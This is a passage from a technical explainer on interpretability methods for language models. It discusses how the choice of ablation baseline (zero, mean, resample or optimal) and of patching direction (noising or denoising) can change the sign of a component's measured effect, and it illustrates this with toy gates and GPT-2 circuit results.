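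The list should also include what the corruption leaves unchanged. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, uses corruptions that change the correct count but keep the structure of the prompt. This works for finding components that depend on the count, but it would miss a component that promotes the same number on every prompt of this form, even if that component often suppressed the correct answer.

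The experimenter should repeat the measurement with a second corruption that changes something different. For example, using the logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected both negative name mover heads as harmful whether they replaced the second "John", the other two names, or all three. Both heads' effects also remained negative when they used noise instead of token replacement in the first two cases.

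*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of corrupting repeated segments in the protein model ESM-3 and concluded that the choice affected the circuit's size more than its underlying mechanism. This is reassuring about the circuit as a whole, but two circuits can perform equally well even if a component's effect has a different sign under each corruption.

If the sign does change, the experimenter should report a separate result for each corruption instead of averaging them. In the table above, swapping the roles gives −2 for the head that lowers the model's answer and 0 for the head that lowers the second name, and reordering the names gives 0 and −2. Both heads average −1, so they look the same in the average even though one responds to the answer and the other to the word order.

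## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resampled or optimised

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that matched corrupted prompts require a new matching rule for every task, and that some tasks may have no good one. Zero, mean and resample ablation avoid this problem because they need only the component and, at most, a set of prompts. But each leaves a different part of the component's output in place, which can make a suppressive component look supportive.

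### Average plus deviation

An experimenter can split a component's output $a$ on one prompt into its average $\bar a$ over a set of prompts and whatever is particular to this prompt:

$$a = \bar a + (a - \bar a).$$

| Ablation | Value inserted | Average part | Deviation on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Removed | Removed |
| Mean | $\bar a$ | Kept | Removed |
| Resample | $a'$, the output on a randomly drawn prompt | Kept | Swapped for another prompt's deviation |

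When the metric is linear, the effect measured against zero is $g\cdot\bar a + g\cdot(a-\bar a)$, and the effect measured against the mean is only the second term. Resample ablation gives $g\cdot(a-a')$, which varies between draws but averages to the effect measured against the mean.

Suppose a model judges whether statements are true, and one of its neurons raises the logit of "True" relative to "False" by 3 on a true statement and by 1 on the matching false statement. The average increase is 2. The metric is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, so on the false statement the neuron contributes −1.

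| Reference value | Effect on the true statement | Effect on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 − 0 = +3 | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| Mean | 3 − 2 = +1 | −1 − (−2) = +1 |
| Output on the matching statement | 3 − 1 = +2 | −1 − (−3) = +2 |

This neuron biases the model towards "True", but less strongly when the statement is false. Zero ablation removes both the bias and the difference between the two cases, so the neuron appears to suppress the correct answer on false statements. Mean ablation keeps the bias and removes only the difference, so it shows that the difference helps the model on both kinds of statement. Mean ablation is therefore better for testing whether the neuron helps to tell true from false, while zero ablation is better for investigating why the model says "True" too often.

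Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacements on one scale. They take two matched prompts with opposite answers and define the dose of a replacement value $v$ as

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the component's outputs on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is its output on the other prompt minus its output on this one. A dose of +1 leaves the component as it is, 0 removes whatever distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 gives the component its value from the other prompt. For the neuron above, zero ablation has a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is well past the value that the neuron takes on a false one. On the false statement the dose is +2. There, setting the neuron to zero doubles its signal that the statement is false, which is why the right answer gains.

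Mean ablation has a dose close to 0 on average if the set contains as many true statements as false ones. On a single pair the dose can be far from 0, because the formula divides by the difference between the two outputs, which can be small. If the neuron's outputs on a pair are 3.0 and 2.9 and the mean over all statements is 2, the dose on the first prompt is −19. The dose of resample ablation depends on which prompt is randomly drawn. Ahmad and colleagues stress that the data, not the experimenter, determine the dose in all three methods.

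The dose given to one component can also change the sign of another's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues studied four instruction-tuned models of seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on true-or-false answers. They changed the dose on those neurons and measured the contribution of later ones. One later neuron in Gemma contributed −2.1 to the right answer's lead in the untouched model and +3.9 once the dose had been lowered far enough. The contributions of most later neurons and similar units changed linearly with the dose between +1 and −1, but levelled off beyond −1. A linear fit therefore can't be used to predict what happens at −2 or −19, doses that a zero or mean ablation may well produce. The study also covers only one task, measured at a single token.

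### Which prompts and positions enter the average

The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. When Wang and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 small, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as the one about Alice, Bob and Carol, rather than over ordinary indirect object sentences. Every ordinary sentence in the task repeats a name, so if a head signals the repetition, its average over those sentences contains the signal. Replacing the head's output with that average would leave the signal in place.

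The same applies to suppressors. If a head lowers the right answer's lead by 1 whenever a name occurs twice and writes nothing otherwise, its effect is 0 when measured against the mean over ordinary sentences and −1 when measured against the mean over sentences with three different names.

When a head's output is replaced with a mean, the token positions averaged over matter as much as the prompts. Suppose a head acts only at the last of 15 positions. There it contributes −3 to the right answer's lead on average, but −2 on the present sentence. Measured against the mean for the last position, its effect is −2 − (−3) = +1. Measured against the mean over all 15 positions, which is −3/15 = −0.2, its effect is −2 − (−0.2) = −1.8. Someone who reports only that they "mean-ablated the head" omits which positions they averaged over, which determines the sign of the effect in this example.

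Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position over 20,000 sentences. Because the sentences differ in length, few reach the latest positions. At the last position of the longest sentence, the "mean" is that sentence's own value, so mean ablation would change nothing. They therefore used one mean pooled over all positions from the length of the shortest sentence onwards. In their zero ablations, they left the first position untouched. It holds a padding token that is the same for every sentence, and heads may attend to it when no other token gives a strong signal, so they treated its value as part of the architecture rather than as information about the sentence.

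Resample ablation has a similar alignment problem. Li and Janson used only the first tokens of a randomly drawn sentence if it was longer than the current one, and padded it on the left if it was shorter. Either method can replace the value at a verb's position with one from a name's position in another sentence.

### When mean and resample ablation disagree

Replacing an activation with resampled values has the same average effect as replacing it with the mean if the model is linear, but in a nonlinear model the two average effects can have opposite signs, even if the only nonlinearity is a single unit with a threshold.

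Suppose the component under study outputs $a$, and a later unit reads $a$ and lowers the metric by $\max(0, a)$, so the later unit has no effect unless $a$ is positive. Across the set of prompts, $a$ is −2, 0 or +2 equally often, so its mean is 0. On the current prompt, $a$ is 0.5, so the later unit lowers the metric by 0.5.

Replacing $a$ with its mean of 0 silences the later unit, so the metric rises by 0.5 and $E = -0.5$. The component looks suppressive. Resample ablation has three possible outcomes:

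| Value drawn | Push against the answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| +2 | 2 | +1.5 |

The average of the three effects is +0.17, so the component now looks supportive. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The component's output on this prompt causes more suppression than its average value would, but less than its values on other prompts cause on average. The difference arises because

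$$\text{average resample effect} - \text{mean effect} = M(\bar a) - \text{average of } M(a'),$$

which is 0 in a linear model and 0 − (−0.67) = 0.67 here.

Two of the three draws give a negative effect, so an experimenter who draws one replacement per prompt or reports the median would see suppression where the average shows support. It is safer to draw many replacements for each prompt and look at their spread before averaging.

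The disagreement can also remain after averaging over prompts. If nothing else in the model changes between prompts, the average resample effect over the whole set is exactly 0, because each value appears equally often as the actual output and as the replacement. Mean ablation over the same three values gives an average effect of −0.67. Resample ablation measures whether it matters that the component's output matches the prompt, so it misses any harm that does not depend on that match.

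### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage caused by replacing a component's value into two kinds. *Deletion* is the loss of the information that the component supplied about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the insertion of misleading information. The inserted value may cause the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with what the other components supply and produce a state that never occurred in training.

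They illustrate the first form with a classifier that has only two inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If that information is deleted, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so the additional loss comes entirely from the inserted value.

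A replacement value that sends a misleading signal to later layers can raise or lower the right answer's score, so it can change the sign of the measured effect. If a head's zeroed output happens to resemble a signal for the right answer, the score rises and the head looks suppressive, even if its normal output did nothing to suppress that answer.

Resample ablation can still put the model in an unfamiliar state. The inserted value comes from a real prompt, but its combination with the rest of the model's state may not be realistic. Li and Janson note that the values inside a network determine one another almost completely, so a neuron's value can usually be worked out from the others in its layer. Nearly any replacement therefore creates a combination that never occurred in training. In practice, what matters is how much that combination disrupts the later layers.

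Their own proposal, *optimal ablation*, replaces the component's output with the constant that disturbs the model least. If $p(x)$ is the model's output distribution on prompt $x$, and $p_r(x)$ is the distribution after setting the component to $r$, the constant is

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(x)\,\|\,p_r(x))\big].$$

There is no formula for $r^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Because $r^*$ is the same for every prompt, substituting it deletes all the information the component carries about the prompt. Zero, mean and resample ablation also delete all of this information but cannot do less damage than $r^*$, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of $r^*$ to spoofing. The mean is the best constant under squared error if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component, but it can be arbitrarily poor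 in a strongly nonlinear model.

Li and Janson tested the methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. They used counterfactual ablation as the reference, which replaces a component's value with its value from a matched sentence with different names. They regard it as the best earlier measure of the effect of deleting a component, because the value from a matched sentence conflicts little with the rest of the run.

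| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

So for the median component, about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable, since a better constant removed just as much information. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from the other methods. The choice of prompts used to compute the mean made little difference here. Averaging over sentences with unrelated names gave a rank correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.825 for ordinary sentences, although a few heads could still have changed rank.

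Li and Janson, however, measure damage as KL divergence from the model's own predictions, so these figures do not distinguish a suppressor from a helpful head. They note in an appendix that no reduced model can do better than the full one under this measure, which is partly why they chose it. A search that rewards correct answers may drop components that worsen the model's performance on one task, and they want the explanation to include such components. Measuring loss against the true labels would allow an ablated model to beat the original, and so could reveal a harmful component.

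An experimenter could also insert $r^*$ and measure the logit difference, which does have a sign. The result would resemble mean ablation, and a head that lowers the right answer's lead equally on every prompt would again have an effect of 0. Choosing the constant to maximise the logit difference would not work, because in a linear model a larger step in the helpful direction always increases it, so there is no best value.

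### Results under more than one ablation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation can materially change patching results, and therefore the circuit that a search recovers. They also found that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. In Pythia models, circuits extracted from common and from rare tokens looked different but worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. So if two ablations give different lists of components, this alone does not show that the mechanisms differ.

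In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) directly compared two ways of replacing the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last token. They either zeroed it or swapped in the layer's output on another prompt to which the model had responded similarly, and they measured each method's effect as the average squared change in the logit difference. On factual questions in GPT-2 small, swapping the first MLP layer's output had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it. In one case, a value taken from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct completion of "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" from first place to 95th. The first MLP layer ranked ninth of 24 by zero ablation alone and first by their combined method.

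Li and Janson would call much of that additional effect spoofing and try to remove it. Guo, Du and Chen treat it as the finding, since a layer whose output can disrupt the model's answers so badly must normally carry information the model uses, in this case mostly which relation the question is about. The two positions are compatible because spoofing distorts a measurement of how much the model depends on a component, but is useful evidence of what information the component carries.

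As a check, replacing zero ablation with mean ablation changed the size of the swap-minus-ablation difference but not its sign in the two layers studied most closely. The sign shows which intervention disturbs the answer more, but not whether a layer promotes or suppresses the answer, because squaring gives a rise of 1 and a fall of 1 the same score.

Head rankings can also be stable across replacement values. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the eight backup heads in the indirect object circuit, which take over when the name movers fail, among 141 candidates. They ranked heads by how much their effects grew after the name movers were removed, using zeros, means, resampled values and Gaussian noise as replacements. The probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head was between 0.941 and 0.974 for all four.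 Ranking heads by their effects in the intact model gave only 0.603 to 0.753, so the choice of ranking measure mattered far more than the replacement value. However, the ranking uses the size of each effect and ignores its sign.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zeroed the attention heads and MLP layers that a search had picked out for one task. Across six tasks and five models, this reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself. Their conclusions also held with mean ablation. However, they measured accuracy after removing the whole circuit, so a few heads could change from suppressive to supportive under the other baseline without altering the overall result.

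All three checks are good reasons to believe that a component or circuit matters. But none of them tested whether a single component's effect on the right answer kept the same sign, so a claim of inhibition still needs to be retested with a second reference value.

Park and colleagues' results show why a second replacement value is worth testing. Zeroing a reasoning model's reasoning heads raised its score on the AIME 2024 problems, but zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions raised it almost as much, from 40.0 to 50.0 per cent. On the 2025 problems, zeroing the trivia heads raised the score from 43.3 to 50.0 per cent, while zeroing the reasoning heads raised it only to 46.6. In a smaller model of the same family, zeroing the trivia heads reduced every score to zero. If the gains are more than chance, they may come from removing the heads' constant output rather than their response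 to each problem. Mean ablation would help separate these two possibilities because it keeps the constant output.

### Where zero is a natural resting value

The objections to zero are weakest when the unit is often zero anyway. The clearest case is a feature in a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Most features are exactly zero on any given token. Setting an active feature to zero therefore puts it in the state it is in nearly all the time, and the comparison shows what happens when the feature is absent.

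*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines zero and mean ablation for a feature with activation $z$ that writes in direction $d$. Zero ablation subtracts $z\,d$ from the model's activation vector, while mean ablation adds $(r - z)\,d$ for a fixed reference $r$. Both leave the autoencoder's reconstruction error unchanged. When the feature is inactive, zero ablation changes nothing and correctly gives an effect of 0, but mean ablation switches the feature on at strength $r$ and measures the effect of doing so.

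Replacing an active feature with its mean can reverse the sign of the measured effect, as it did for the hypothetical head with three reference values. A feature that works against the answer looks supportive on any prompt where it is less active than average. Most people who ask whether a feature suppresses an answer want to know what it does when it is present, so zero is the better reference for that question.

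In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing one feature at every position but the first raised this to 0.403, so the feature suppressed the answer relative to a baseline of zero. A method that selects features by how their activity varies with the answer had ranked this feature 23rd of 39. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Guo, Li and Chen chose the example after the main analysis, as an illustration.

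Their wider results suggest that such correlations are a poor guide to the sign of an ablation's effect. Across four model-autoencoder pairs, predictions from the metric's gradient had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of the ablations that had any effect, compared with only 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from a regression of the answer's score on the feature's activation. Part of the shortfall may be due to features that fire only earlier in the prompt, because the regression uses only the final position and so predicts no change for them.

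Zero is harder to justify as a replacement value for attention heads. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it cannot output zero by attending to nothing. If a head attends to the first token when no other token is relevant, its resting output is whatever it reads from that token, which need not be zero. An experimenter could estimate this resting output by averaging the head's output over prompts where nearly all its attention is on the first token.

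Training can also make zero a neutral value. Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero during training, so the later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a part is missing. Li and Janson expect zero ablation to measure deletion accurately in a model trained this way to cope with missing components. They also expect such a model to spread each computation over many components so that it can survive the losses. The measured effect of any one suppressor would then be more trustworthy, but smaller and harder to detect.

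## Choosing which run to edit: noising or denoising

Noising and denoising both compare a component's clean output with its corrupted output. The other components carry clean values in noising and corrupted values in denoising, except where the patch changes them. If a component's effect depends on the values of the other components, the two directions can give effects of different sizes or even opposite signs. Zero and mean ablation normally edit the clean run, so they are like noising in this respect.

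Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as testing whether a component's clean output is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as testing whether that output is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other.

Whether a patch counts as noising or denoising depends on which prompt the experimenter calls clean. Inserting an output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run is noising if the Colosseum prompt is clean, and denoising if the Louvre prompt is clean. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses this symmetry on 160 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair has a short-term answer and the other has a long-term answer. It denoises each pair twice, once with each prompt as the clean one, which gives the same results as noising it once and denoising it once.

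### AND and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an imaginary circuit of three components, A, B and C, in which only C connects to the output. Suppose each is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

If C is an AND gate with inputs A and B, it is on only when both are on. Noising either input switches C off, so noising finds both. Denoising only one input leaves C off, because the other is still off. Denoising one component at a time therefore finds only C.

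If C is an OR gate, it is on when at least one input is on. Noising A alone does nothing because B keeps C on, so noising misses both inputs. Denoising either one switches C on, so denoising finds both. (In their paragraph on the OR gate, Heimersheim and Nanda write "denoising" in places where they mean noising.)

An AND gate becomes an OR gate if the experimenter swaps the clean and corrupted labels on the two prompts and scores the other answer. The first answer requires both inputs to come from the first prompt, so one input from the second prompt is enough to produce the second answer.

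Their other example is a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean output already reflects the clean head and words, so restoring that output alone restores the answer.

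### A component that suppresses another's signal

Neither gate contains a component that works against the answer. A simple inhibitory gate is

$$Y = A - 0.5\,A\,B,$$

where $Y$ is the metric, $A$ supports the answer and $B$ halves whatever $A$ contributes. Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and neither depends on the other.

| Run | A | B | Y | Effect of the patched component |
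|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no patch | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Clean, A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 |
| Clean, B noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Corrupted, no patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Corrupted, A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Corrupted, B denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Noising B raises the metric from 0.5 to 1, so B looks suppressive. Denoising B changes nothing because A is off and there is nothing to suppress. An experimenter who only denoises will not see B's effect directly, but may notice that denoising A gives a metric of 1, which is twice the clean value and 200 per cent of the gap between the two runs.

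This clue disappears if B takes its value from A, as a suppressor might if it reads what earlier layers predict. Denoising A would then also switch B on, and the metric would return to its clean value of 0.5.

By contrast, if a component B only adds a fixed negative amount, as in $Y = A - 0.5B$, switching it on lowers the metric by 0.5 whether A is on or off. B therefore has an effect of −0.5 in both directions. Comparing the directions can help distinguish a component that writes against the answer from one that weakens another component's support for it.

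The comparison also depends on where the experimenter patches. In the inhibitory gate, some later part of the model combines A and B. Suppose instead that a single head combines them and writes the result, −0.5, into the residual stream. The head writes this only when A is on, but denoising inserts the stored −0.5 into a run where A is off, and the metric still falls by 0.5. So denoising can find the head that carries out the suppression even when it misses the signal that triggers it.

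### The interaction term

A short derivation gives the exact difference between the two directions. Take two components, and let $f_{ij}$ be the metric when the first is in state $i$ and the second, $b$, is in state $j$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The effects of $b$ are

$$E_{\text{noising}} = f_{11} - f_{10}, \qquad E_{\text{denoising}} = f_{01} - f_{00}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

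$$E_{\text{noising}} - E_{\text{denoising}} = f_{11} - f_{10} - f_{01} + f_{00}.$$

The right-hand side is the interaction term, the amount by which $b$'s effect changes when the other component goes from corrupted to clean. Swapping the two components doesn't change this term, so both have the same gap between their noising and denoising effects.

If the interaction term is larger in magnitude than either effect, noising and denoising can give effects of opposite sign. Suppose that $f_{00} = 0$, $f_{10} = 3$, $f_{01} = 1$ and $f_{11} = 2$. In the clean run, the metric is 2, and noising $b$ raises it to 3, so $b$ has an effect of −1. In the corrupted run, the metric is 0, and denoising $b$ raises it to 1, so $b$ has an effect of +1. The interaction term is 2 − 3 − 1 + 0 = −2. Component $b$ supports the answer when the other component is corrupted, but works against it when the other component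 is clean.

| Circuit | Metric | Noising effect of b | Denoising effect of b | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $ab$ | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | $a + b - ab$ | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Addition | $a + b$ | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Fixed suppression | $a - 0.5b$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Inhibitory gate | $a - 0.5ab$ | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sign flip | $3a + b - 2ab$ | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The experimenter needs both signed effects to identify a suppressor, because the interaction term alone is not enough. The interaction term is negative for the OR gate, where both components help, and also for the inhibitory gate, where one of them harms. It is zero for both addition and fixed suppression.

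Averaging the two directions can hide a component's effect. For two components, the average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player's share is the change it makes on joining, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In the sign-flip example, $b$ adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. The other component's value is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The two values add up to the full difference between the clean and corrupted runs, but the zero makes $b$ look irrelevant even though patching it changes the metric in both noising and denoising.

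*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the Shapley value splits each interaction evenly among the inputs involved. Here $b$ receives its own +1 and half of the −2 interaction, which sum to zero.

Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses them to divide a head's importance among its queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and its values, which determine what it copies. This requires testing all eight combinations of clean and corrupted queries, keys and values. With three or more components, the Shapley value is no longer the average of the noising and denoising effects, because it also includes effects measured when only some of the other components are clean. It can still be zero for a component that helps in some states and harms in others.

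### Interactions in GPT-2

In a real model, many other components change between the two runs. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the noising effect still equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term with the same formula. The "other component" in that formula now stands for everything that reaches later layers without passing through the patched component, including the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer.

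They also show what limits the size of the interaction when the metric is a smooth function of the residual stream:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and the last factor measures how sharply the later layers' response $\Psi$ curves between the two states. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the effects of the two changes add up. Noising and denoising therefore tend to give similar results when the prompts are similar.

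Their measurements in GPT-2 small fit this. They ranked all the attention heads once by noising and once by denoising, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names in the indirect object task. With three unrelated names, it fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also examined 129 transformers that the compiler Tracr had built from short programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. A search method may therefore do well on these models with either noising or denoising and still miss components in a trained model.

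In the indirect object task with unrelated names, noising and denoising each missed different heads in GPT-2 small. Name mover head 9.9 had the largest denoising effect of any head (+2.575), but its noising effect ranked only twelfth (+0.294). Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising. The corrupted prompt repeats no name, so restoring one of these heads alone does not give the later heads the input they need, much as in the AND gate.

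Heimersheim and Nanda recommend similar prompts for exploratory work, partly because such prompts make denoising more sensitive. But noising and denoising can agree and still miss relevant components. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of replacing them, the two rankings nearly matched, yet even noising left all four induction heads outside the top 26. These heads help detect the repetition, which remains after a swap.

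The negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, have negative effects under both denoising and noising. With unrelated names, their denoising effects were about −1.6 and −0.8, and their noising effects were −1.25 and −0.83. The simple inhibitory gate would have had zero effect under denoising. The heads probably differ from the gate because a negative name mover's stored output lowers the score for "Mary" even when it is patched into a sentence that doesn't contain that name.

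The harm these heads do still depends on other components. Also ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 roughly halved their noising effects, to −0.62 and −0.41. Ablating the name movers changed the effect of head 10.7 to +0.27, matching the sign change Wang and colleagues reported. Another head, 11.2, went from −0.36 to +0.24. These sign flips occur in a trained model, but they come from ablating a chosen group of heads in the clean run, not from switching between noising and denoising.

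*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), which mean-ablated combinations of ten heads from the same circuit, also found heads whose importance is hard to see one at a time. Heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed substantially in pairs. Induction heads and S-inhibition heads mostly depended on each other, like inputs to an AND gate, whereas induction heads and duplicate-token heads could largely stand in for one another, like inputs to an OR gate.

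### Sorting connections into gates

If noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates, comparing the two should show which is which. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a method on this idea. They search for a circuit twice, once in each direction, and sort the edges (connections between components) by where they turn up:

- An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate.
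- An edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge that both find belongs to an ADDER gate, in which the inputs contribute independently.

They first tested the logic on a one-layer toy model with two heads, each writing a constant 1. Applying $\max(0, x-1)$ to the sum $x$ of the two outputs gives an AND gate, because the result is 1 only when both heads are present. Applying $1-\max(0, 1-x)$ gives an OR gate. For the ADDER gate, they raised one head's output to 1.5 and left positive sums unchanged, so the result was 2.5 with both heads, 1 or 1.5 with one, and 0 with neither. The search results matched the predictions, except that methods that remove edges step by step could still find one of the two inputs in the direction that should miss both. For example, once such a search has discarded one input to an OR gate, removing the other has a large effect.

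They then applied the method to GPT-2 small on the indirect object, greater-than and grammatical agreement tasks, using three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR edges, removing one did little damage. For ADDER edges, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one.

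The labels also fit the known circuit. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, while OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

Searching in both directions made the circuits more complete, meaning that removing them damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. It also made them more consistent across random seeds. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For 5,000-edge circuits on the indirect object task, searching in both directions reduced the average difference by about 510 edges with EdgePruning and by 14.5 with a gradient-based method. However, the combined version of EdgePruning averages the results of two separate searches, which would reduce random variation even if the logic of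 gates had no effect.

The method's labels are reliable only if the two circuits have about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is much larger, for instance, many ADDER edges will be missing from the denoising circuit and will be mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than circuits found by noising.

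More importantly for suppression, the method has no inhibitory gate. Chen and colleagues claim that any circuit can be broken down into AND, OR and ADDER gates, but their searches and checks rely on KL divergence, which does not show whether an edge helps or harms the answer. If we apply the same rules to the effect sizes in the earlier table, $b$ in the inhibitory gate becomes an AND edge, because only noising detects it. The fixed suppressor becomes an ADDER edge, and so does $b$ in the sign-flip example, even though its contribution is not independent.

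Recording the signed change in the logit difference as well as the KL divergence would distinguish most of these cases. An effect of −0.5 under noising and 0 under denoising suggests an inhibitory gate, while +0.5 and 0 suggests an AND gate.

### Redundant causes

Mueller connects the OR gate to overdetermination, an old problem in the philosophy of causation. On the counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock caused it to break.

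Something similar could happen in a network if two neurons both activate a third whose activation is already near its maximum. Ablating just one of the two changes little, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown. Mueller places backup heads in this category. They are the best-known real example of an OR gate. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and their backups together, the right name's lead fell by 1.30, compared with 0.67 for the sum of their separate effects. Ablating single components can identify the active cause, but it reveals the backup only after the active cause has been disabled.

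Like Heimersheim and Nanda, Mueller recommends testing in both directions. In his more general version, the experimenter ablates a component when it is active and injects a high activation when it is not. A component counts as a cause if either test has an effect. He adds that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that do the same job usually add to one another's effects, so each is still detectable by itself.

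Testing both directions may not be enough for suppressors. Suppose that two components, $B_1$ and $B_2$, can each halve A's contribution, and that having both on does no more than having one:

$$Y = A - 0.5\,A\,\max(B_1, B_2).$$

Noising $B_1$ has no effect because $B_2$ still halves the contribution, and denoising $B_1$ has no effect because A is off in the corrupted run. The same holds for $B_2$, so neither test finds either suppressor. Noising both together raises the metric from 0.5 to 1 and reveals the suppression. Another way to find them is to denoise A first and then each suppressor in turn, which lowers the metric from 1 to 0.5.

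Testing every pair of components in a large model takes a lot of compute, and testing every larger group is impossible. A practical compromise is to group components that have similar attention patterns or write in similar directions, and test each group together. An experimenter who skips this step can conclude only that no single component had a suppressive effect, because several components may still suppress the answer together.

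### Patching that removes the conflict

Denoising can also change the problem the later layers solve. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models several worked examples, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", in which the arithmetic operator was hidden, and asked them to apply the same operator to new numbers. In the corrupted prompts, one of the examples followed a different operator. This example often misled the models, even when seven others used the right one.

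Jiao and colleagues describe two stages, in which heads in the early and middle layers bring in the conflicting evidence and late heads then help settle which operator wins. They wanted to find the late heads whose support for the right operator drops most when the conflict appears.

Jiao and colleagues argue that activation patching is the wrong tool for identifying heads that resolve a conflict in the prompt. Patching an early head's output from a prompt without the conflict into the run with the conflict may improve the answer because the late heads no longer have a conflict to resolve. The early head would then look as if it helped to resolve the conflict, when the patch had only removed it. They expect this to produce false positives systematically, but they give the argument in a single paragraph and don't test it.

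The objection is sound, though it applies to the interpretation rather than the measurement. The early head's output does affect the answer, but this doesn't show that the head resolves conflicts. Denoising a late head has a similar problem, because its stored output comes from a run with no conflict to resolve.

Instead, Jiao and colleagues measured each late head's direct contribution to the two operators, with and without the conflict. This method leaves each head's input unchanged but ignores any effect through later components. They therefore also masked the selected heads with the conflict still in the prompt. In the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), masking five late heads improved performance by about 10 per cent in relative terms, while masking random heads slightly reduced it. In a four-billion-parameter model from the same family, the improvement was less than 2 per cent.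 These results support the claim that the selected heads work against the right answer when the examples disagree, but the evidence is much stronger for the smaller model.

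## Choosing the output quantity to measure

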